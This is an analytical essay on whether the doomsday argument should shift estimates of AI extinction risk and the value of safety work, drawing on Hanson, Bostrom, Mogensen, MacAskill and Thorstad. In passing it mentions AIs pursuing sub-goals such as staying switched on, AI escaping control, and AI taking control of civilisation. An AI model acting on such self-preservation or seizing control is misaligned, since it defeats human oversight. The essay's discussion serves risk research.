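In 2010 Robin Hanson compared five ways of estimating existential risk. He gave the doomsday argument some weight, though less than he might have, because it relies on the self-sampling assumption, which he found much less plausible than the self-indication assumption. He gave little weight to models of how a particular danger would unfold, because most had little formal structure and amounted to vague intuition. He thought extrapolating from smaller disasters, such as past wars and pandemics, was more solid, though it usually gave low estimates. His main reasons for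 worry were the Great Filter and Grace's argument that the filter probably lies ahead of us.

Hanson put no numbers on these weights. His low opinion of informal hazard models is also relevant to anyone who cites him against the doomsday argument, since most people arrive at a p(doom) in much the same way.

Other researchers start from humanity's long survival and draw a more reassuring conclusion. The philosopher Toby Ord worked with Andrew Snyder-Beattie and Michael Bonsall to calculate an upper bound on the background rate of human extinction. Beard and colleagues list this bound among the estimates that use historical frequencies. Such estimates need care because of what researchers call the *anthropic shadow*. A disaster that had killed all our ancestors would have left nobody to record it, so our history can't contain one, however common such disasters are on planets like ours.

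Bostrom won't apply the doomsday argument, but he accepts correcting for the anthropic shadow, which is also reasoning about observers. The correction adjusts how strongly past survival counts as evidence that a hazard is small, and it requires no assumption about how many people will live in the future. It is of little use for AI, which has no long record to correct.

Some researchers have looked for a better version of the doomsday argument. Mogensen's paper argues from our apparent importance, and the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of it reports that Mogensen thinks this version avoids a flaw in the original. The institute was a research centre at Oxford, so academics as well as forum users have taken an interest in such arguments. But researchers can try to repair an argument without using it in their estimates.

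### How people arrive at AI estimates

Beard and colleagues list the doomsday argument and related arguments as a basis for estimates of existential risk in general, but not of the risk from AI. Every source on AI in their collection relied at least partly on subjective opinion, most commonly through surveys that average such opinions.

The review predates the recent advances in AI, but people still seem to make estimates in much the same way. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, calls such figures wild guesses that reflect a "gut feeling". Nobody can check whether birth rank influenced an estimate made this way, because the reasoning isn't spelled out.

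Field's survey gives some indirect evidence. To find out what divides experts, Field used a language model to extract the main objections and replies from 42 interviews about AI risk, then turned the top nine objections into statements for 111 experts to rate. The statements cover questions such as whether AGI is too far away to worry about and whether people can simply switch off an AI that behaves badly. None of them mentions birth rank, though it may have come up in the interviews. Field does not report the respondents' own p(doom)s, so the survey can't show how any of them reached a number.

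Koçak and colleagues studied 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast* from 2018 to March 2026. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk and sorted the causal arguments behind them into 70 mechanisms, 38 optimistic and 32 pessimistic. The most common pessimistic mechanism, used by 12 speakers, is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals eliminates humanity. None of the 70 uses birth rank, and the closest to the doomsday argument is perhaps an optimistic one, in which civilisations that create threats to themselves face a survival filter and become more resilient by getting through it.

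Koçak and colleagues catalogued causal stories, and Leslie never claimed that birth rank causes anything. A guest could have explained the whole doomsday argument on the podcast without adding a mechanism to the list, so the argument's absence from the list is weaker evidence than it seems.

Structured questioning, which Beard and colleagues recommend for AI in particular, would make experts' reasoning visible. In the Delphi technique, which the research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s, each expert gives an estimate with reasons, and a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary. The experts then revise their figures, and those with extreme views have to defend them. If someone had raised their estimate because of birth rank, the others would find out and could object, or ask whether the starting figure already took our place in history into account.

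### Whether there are good reasons for leaving it out

Bostrom and Hanson both considered the argument and gave reasons for discounting it. People who estimate AI risk are less likely to have such reasons. In Field's survey, 63% of the experts had never heard of *instrumental convergence*, or knew it only by name. The idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, is far more central to AI risk than the self-sampling assumption. Many of these experts have probably never considered whether their birth rank is evidence about extinction.

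For someone who sets their credence in the doomsday argument partly by what experts do, Bostrom's decision to leave it out is some evidence against using it. An engineer's omission is not evidence about whether the argument is sound if the engineer has never heard of it.

Simpson suspects that people resist the argument because its conclusion is unwelcome, and recommends working through it with urns and balls before applying it to humanity. Unwelcomeness may explain some of the general public's resistance, but it doesn't explain well why existential-risk researchers leave the argument out, since they often publish alarming estimates, such as a 50% chance that everyone dies.

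The forum post *The Meta-Anthropic Argument* offers a more substantial reason, which is that the doomsday argument gets its odd result by leaving out nearly everything we know, including when we live. If the omitted facts make us unusual in some relevant way, reasoning as if we were typical will mislead us. This is a fair warning about treating oneself as a random human. But leaving out evidence temporarily is not in itself a mistake, because anyone who uses Bayes' rule sets a piece of evidence aside and then adds it back. The objection works only if nobody can say what we should believe without the omitted facts, and the charge of double counting rests on the same difficulty.

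*Apocalypse Now?* defends the doomsday argument by challenging sceptics to explain why they treat themselves as typical in other matters but not in their position in time. For example, if you don't know your blood type, you assume that you probably have a common one. You also estimate how long you will live from how long other people have lived.

One answer is that we have counted blood types and recorded many deaths, so we are inferring something about one member from what we know of the population. The doomsday argument instead infers the size of an uncounted population from one member's position. Simpson can reply that the urn example does the same and nobody objects to it. That leaves the earlier disagreement about whether being born is enough like drawing a ball.

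People also object that someone in the distant past could have used the argument and been wrong. One of the first billion humans could have concluded that no more than a few billion people would ever be born, but more than 117 billion already have been. Simpson answers that a method that is right 98% of the time should fail for 2% of the people who use it, including those who lived very early. That is correct, but the answer works only for someone who is not very early, and we don't know whether we are.

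Researchers may have a more practical reason for leaving the argument out. Much of their work compares hazards or looks for ways to reduce them, and birth rank does not show how an AI might escape control or which safeguard would stop it. Beard and colleagues count that kind of insight as part of utility, and they give the argument their lowest rating for utility. This is a good reason to spend little time on the argument, but it doesn't show that estimates of the total risk should stay the same.

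Two optimistic speakers in Koçak and colleagues' study argued that a valid probability requires past cases and a known mechanism, and concluded that nobody can give a probability of doom from AI. That standard would also rule out estimates based on the doomsday argument. Someone who accepts it can consistently ignore the doomsday argument, but they can't also offer a p(doom) of 10%. A survey could ask people who do give a p(doom) whether they know the doomsday argument and, if so, why their figure leaves it out. Their answers could help show whether they omit it for a reason or out of habit.

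## What a revised estimate would mean for priorities

Suppose the person with the 10% estimate accepts the whole argument and now puts early doom at 99%. For this person, a given piece of AI safety work usually becomes less valuable, even though doom seems more likely. The value of safety work depends on how much it changes the chance of survival and on what survival would lead to, and the doomsday shift alters both.

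### Why the size of the future drops out

Many writers on existential risk value safety work by the number of people who could live if humanity survives. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) examines one such calculation by Nick Bostrom. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, there will be about 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation (the number of lives multiplied by the change in probability).

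The doomsday argument divides each future's probability by the number of people in it, and this way of valuing futures multiplies by the same number. For a starting estimate p and a population ratio R, the expected number of people under late doom (its probability times its total) is

early-doom total × (1 − p)R ÷ (pR + 1 − p)

When R is large, almost all of the denominator is pR. R then cancels, and the result approaches

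early-doom total × (1 − p) ÷ p

For someone who starts with a 10% chance of early doom, this is nine times 200 billion, or 1.8 trillion people. Without the shift, a 90% chance of 200 trillion people would come to 180 trillion. If late doom contained 50 quadrillion people, the figure without the shift would rise to 45 quadrillion, but the figure with it would still be 1.8 trillion. For someone who starts from Irving's 50%, the figure with the shift is only 200 billion, the same as the number of people in early doom.

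With more than two futures, the expected total after the shift is the harmonic mean of their totals. The smallest futures dominate that mean, so adding vastly more descendants to the largest future hardly changes it.

### What one percentage point is worth

Suppose a research programme would cut the risk-specific estimate from 10% to 9%. If birth rank is irrelevant, the chance of survival rises by one percentage point, from 90% to 91%. After the full shift, it rises only from about 0.89% to 1.00%. The table shows the expected number of extra people from this cut and from two others of the same size.

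| Cut in the starting estimate | Late doom of 200 trillion, no shift | Same, after the shift | Late doom of 50 quadrillion, no shift | Same, after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 49% | 2 trillion | 8.1 billion | 500 trillion | 8.2 billion |
| 10% to 9% | 2 trillion | 218 billion | 500 trillion | 222 billion |
| 2% to 1% | 2 trillion | 8.7 trillion | 500 trillion | 10 trillion |

In the bottom row, with 200 trillion people in late doom, the cut from 2% to 1% raises the chance of survival from about 5% to 9% after the shift, which makes the cut more than four times as valuable as it was without the shift. The shift makes small cuts more valuable if the starting estimate is below 1 ÷ (1 + √R), which is about 3% here, and less valuable if it is above that. A forecaster who gives 1% could therefore take the argument as a reason to spend more on safety, but Irving could not. With 50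 quadrillion people in late doom, the threshold for the starting estimate falls to 0.2%.

In Bostrom's calculation, reducing extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. For someone who starts with a 10% estimate, the shift lowers that to about 200,000. That is still a lot of lives for such a tiny change, but it no longer makes every other good cause look trivial.

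This loss of value requires near certainty that the argument works. Someone who gives SSA a credence of 10%, and averages the values in the same way as the probabilities, would raise their estimate of early doom from 10% to 19%. But the value of cutting the risk from 10% to 9% would fall only from 2 trillion people to about 1.8 trillion, because the calculation without the shift still gets 90% of the weight. A small credence in SSA can therefore change a forecast substantially while barely changing priorities.

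### Whether to choose by these probabilities

The increase from 0.89% to 1.00% is the difference between two forecasts, one for a world with the programme and one for a world without it. A decision-maker may question whether this difference measures what the programme would achieve.

The original probabilities cover three cases: a 9% chance of a disaster that the programme could not stop, a 1% chance of one that it would stop, and a 90% chance of no disaster. Someone certain that nobody will fund the programme multiplies the probability of both kinds of disaster by 1,000, and concludes that there is a 9.9% chance that it would have saved humanity. Someone certain that it will go ahead multiplies only the probability of the unstoppable kind, and concludes that there is about a 0.01% chance that the programme makes the difference. The programme therefore looks very valuable to people who have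 decided against it, but would seem nearly pointless to them if they changed their minds.

Bostrom's Adam was in a similar position. Under SSA he should have expected a deer to appear, but that gave him no power to make one appear. One reasonable response is to use SSA only for forecasting, if at all, and to make decisions using ordinary chances. On that view, the programme is worth a full percentage point, whatever the person believes about birth rank.

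### Mogensen's argument from importance

Even if we reject the inference from birth rank, Mogensen's second doomsday argument, which is based on our apparent importance, could still apply. Mogensen counts a person as important if some action open to them would greatly change the expected value of human history, for better or worse. A generation that could have prevented extinction would therefore count as important even if it failed or never tried.

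In the earlier example, 10 billion people live during the dangerous period, which Carl Sagan called the "time of perils". Being one of them is 1,000 times more likely if the future is short than if it is long, which raises a 5% chance of extinction to 98%.

Birth rank gives the same numbers, but Mogensen thinks that only the version of the argument based on importance still works under SIA. In either future, exactly one person occupies my place and time. Under SSA, the fact that I am that person by itself favours the short future by just enough to cancel the extra weight SIA gives the long one.

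Your location also implies that you were born before everyone who exists only in the long future, so learning your birth rank adds no evidence. Mogensen compares this to hearing a witness report that a mugger wore a blue jumper, then being told that the witness reported either a blue jumper or a green elephant. But "I am here now" does not imply that you are important. Mogensen concludes that your importance is further evidence for extinction, and that SIA can't cancel it because you have already used SIA to cancel the evidence from your location.

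That last step does not follow, because a fact can be irrelevant even if nothing you know implies it. In the example, once you know that you are among the first 100 billion people, your importance adds no evidence about whether humanity survives. The argument needs a case in which important people are a smaller share of early humans if humanity survives than if it does not, and Mogensen does not describe one.

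For those who do accept it, Mogensen considers ways to avoid the conclusion. We might be typical if the danger never ended, but a permanent 15% risk per century would make extinction more likely than not within 450 years. The danger might instead fall and then return when the stars burn out. Our level of risk could then be typical, but we would still be unusually important, because far fewer lives would be at stake so late in history.

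The remaining option is to become less confident that we can affect the long run at all. Perhaps the effects of whatever we do disappear in complicated networks and sluggish institutions, leaving us powerless to change it. Mogensen leans towards this answer but is unsure whether reducing extinction risk would then still be a high priority.

### People who think their work on AI is pivotal

Some people in AI have more reason than most to think they are important. In *Import AI 477* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, introduces a lecture to the International Monetary Fund about rapid AI progress. He calls himself "a principle agent behind what is happening in AI" and says he takes this responsibility extremely seriously.

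Mogensen's argument is no stronger for someone who is more important than other people alive now. If a thousand people will ever matter as much as Clark, their share of everyone who ever lives is a thousand times smaller with a long future than with a short one, the same factor as before. According to the Global Priorities Institute's summary, it likewise makes no difference whether we are among the most important 10 billion people or the most important 100 million.

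But the argument implies that such a person's work is less valuable than they supposed, because either humanity probably has no long future to protect or their work probably has little effect on that future.

Calling the importance an illusion may not help, because the *appearance* of importance could be just as rare. Few generations have had nuclear weapons and advanced AI to make them feel decisive. That reply works better if people in many periods wrongly believe that everything depends on them. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) gives the example of the Chinese statesman Li Si, who over two thousand years ago urged his ruler to crush the feudal lords at once because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

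William MacAskill doubts that we live at the most influential time. His doubt is separate from the doomsday argument, which he thinks SIA cancels. He calls a time influential if spending a given amount of resources directly, rather than investing them, can do a lot of expected good. He tests the claim that we are among the million or so most influential people ever, in a civilisation that goes on to settle the stars.

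If 100 trillion people are still to come, the prior probability of being among that million is one in 100 million. Raising it to 10% would require evidence about ten million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. One common standard treats a ratio of 100 as decisive, and MacAskill thinks informal arguments about future technology fall far short of ten million.

He also finds the claim "fishy". If we conclude that we live at the decisive moment of all history, we should suspect our reasoning, just as we would suspect that a supposedly shuffled pack dealt in perfect order had never been shuffled. People notice what is happening around them more easily than what mattered in 1600, and those who want action on extinction risk may be biased towards thinking the risk is high.

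Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that MacAskill's version of the claim assumes that humanity survives, while people who think this is a decisive time usually mean that survival is in doubt. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation is the last, the prior probability of being among the million most influential people still to come is at least about 1 in 77,000, which is thirteen orders of magnitude above the lowest figure MacAskill gives.

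The reply is correct but not very comforting, because nearly all of the 1 in 77,000 comes from the possibility that this generation is the last. Someone who uses this prior and then becomes convinced that they are exceptionally influential has more reason to accept the conclusion of Mogensen's first paper, that extinction is near.

MacAskill's second argument is that influence has grown with knowledge. An educated European in 1600 might have believed in werewolves, had no idea how long humanity could last, and held moral views we would deplore. Such a person would have done better to pass their money to us, and perhaps we should pass ours to later people who know more. Mogensen objects that the returns on investing may have risen along with the returns on spending, in which case the trend gives no reason to save.

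MacAskill has since moved some way towards the view he doubted. An interview with him by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, has a section headed "Will was wrong(ish) on AI timelines and hinge of history".

### Fatalism and people now alive

Leslie took humanity's poor prospects of colonising the galaxy as a reason to try to improve them, and he did not think the doomsday argument should lead to despair. The evidence behind the starting estimate includes what people do to reduce the danger.

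Leslie's own figures support his answer to fatalism. He starts with a 5% risk of extinction, which the doomsday argument raises to 40%. If people halved the original risk to 2.5%, the same shift would raise it to about 25%. An effort that reduces the risk by two and a half percentage points on the ordinary evidence would therefore reduce it by about fifteen after the shift. His answer is less encouraging for someone who starts at 10% and multiplies the odds by 1,000, because halving that initial risk raises the chance of survival only from 0.9% to 1.9%. The effort makes survival more likely in both cases, so fatalism is a mistake, but how much the effort helps depends on the size of the shift.

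Another reply to despair counts only people alive today, of whom there are about eight billion. On ordinary probabilities, reducing the risk that AI kills everyone by one percentage point would save 80 million of them in expectation. *High risk, low reward*, another paper by Thorstad, allows that some safety work may be cheap enough to justify by its benefits to people alive today.

The reason to protect people alive today does not depend on how many people might live later, but the full shift still affects it. If the only alternative to extinction within a few years is late doom, cutting the pre-shift estimate from 10% to 9% saves about 9 million people in expectation instead of 80 million. The figure would fall further if more people lived before late doom, because the shift would divide the reduction in risk by a larger population while the number of people alive today stayed the same.

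The result changes if humanity might also die out somewhat later. In the earlier example, the chance of extinction is 5% in 2036 and 5% in 2126, with 90% for late doom. The shift raises the chance of extinction in 2036 to 52%. If safety work cuts the original 5% for that year to 4% and adds the difference to late doom, the shifted figure falls to 47%. That saves about 450 million people now alive from dying in 2036, more than five times the figure without the shift. Most of the probability removed from 2036 moves to extinction in 2126, which is still bad for humanity but greatly benefits people who would otherwise have had ten years to live.

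### When high risk makes reducing it less valuable

*High risk, low reward* also shows that pessimism can weaken the case for safety work without any reasoning from birth rank. In its simplest model, every century has the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) ÷ r

If every century carries the same extinction risk, r, and each century humanity survives has value v, the expected value of the future is four centuries' worth when the risk is 20% and almost a thousand when it is 0.1%. Lowering this century's risk alone by a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.001v ÷ r. That is a hundred times as much when the risk is 0.2% as when it is 20%, because people who survive a very dangerous century face the same danger in the next.

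Even if the future becomes more valuable over time, a higher risk estimate still lowers the value of reducing the risk by a given proportion. If each century's value grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth half as much as the present century, while cutting a 0.2% risk by a tenth is worth 50 times as much as the present century.

Thorstad finds one good reply for a pessimist, which is that the danger will soon end. If the 20% risk per century lasts for two centuries and then falls to 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If it lasts for fifty centuries, the same cut is worth only a tenth of one century. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with someone who has that chance every day for a year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive, but the second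 will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

Many people who worry about AI expect something like the dangerous weekend, in which humanity gets through one transition and is then safe. In that case, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a hundredth of the value of the safe future, whether the risk started at 10% or 50%. Thorstad's result therefore doesn't apply to them, provided they can defend the claim that the danger ends. Thorstad argues against relying on growing wisdom, wealth or space settlement to end it. He sets aside the possibility that AI itself would end it, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage other risks.

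The self-sampling assumption (SSA) counts against the view that a short period of danger will be followed by safety. Humanity reaches late doom if it survives such a period. Under a permanent risk of 20% per century, humanity lasts another four centuries on average, with some 54 billion more births at the present rate, so the total number of births stays within early doom. Someone who applies the doomsday shift must therefore move belief towards permanent danger, the case in which safety work has the least long-run value.

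### Which hazard, and when

The doomsday argument is little help in choosing between AI and other hazards, because it raises the probability of early extinction without changing each hazard's share of it. If AI and pandemics would each cause extinction after about the same total number of humans had been born, removing a percentage point of extinction risk from either is worth the same, and the choice depends on which reduction takes fewer resources.

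The value of reducing AI risk still depends on other dangers. In the table, lowering AI risk by one percentage point adds 218 billion expected people if the total risk is 10%, but only 8 billion if other hazards bring the total to 50%. Thorstad finds a similar dependence, without using birth rank, in an estimate for a $250 billion biosecurity programme. In the original model, the programme cost between 13 cents and $5 per year of life saved. The cost is $250 to $1,000 if the total extinction risk is 20% per century and only the programme's effect on this century's risk is counted. Good global health charities save a year of life for about $100. Many pessimists think AI makes up much of the total risk, so their high estimates of AI risk also weaken the long-term case for preventing pandemics.

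In the earlier example, the shift raised the probability of permanent population decline to 82%, so trying to reverse the decline might do more for humanity's long-run prospects than AI safety work. Thorstad makes a similar suggestion without using the shift. If only 20 or 30 billion people are still to be born, raising that number could matter far more than keeping it from falling.

MacAskill's case for waiting to spend is that money invested at a real return of 5% grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. But a fund that pays out after an AI catastrophe can't prevent it. Over the ten years in which Hubinger puts the risk above 10%, the same investment would grow by only 63%. Whether to spend now therefore depends mostly on when dangerous systems will arrive and whether later work could still make them safe. Birth rank provides almost no evidence about either, because it barely distinguishes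 extinction in 2036 from extinction in 2126.

Someone who accepts the full shift has a reason to value delay. In the two-date example, suppose slower development moves one percentage point of the original probability of extinction from 2036 to 2126, without making long-run survival any more likely. With the full shift applied, the chance of extinction in 2036 then falls from 52% to 42%. In expectation, the delay would spare about 800 million people now alive, ten times as many as under the original probabilities.
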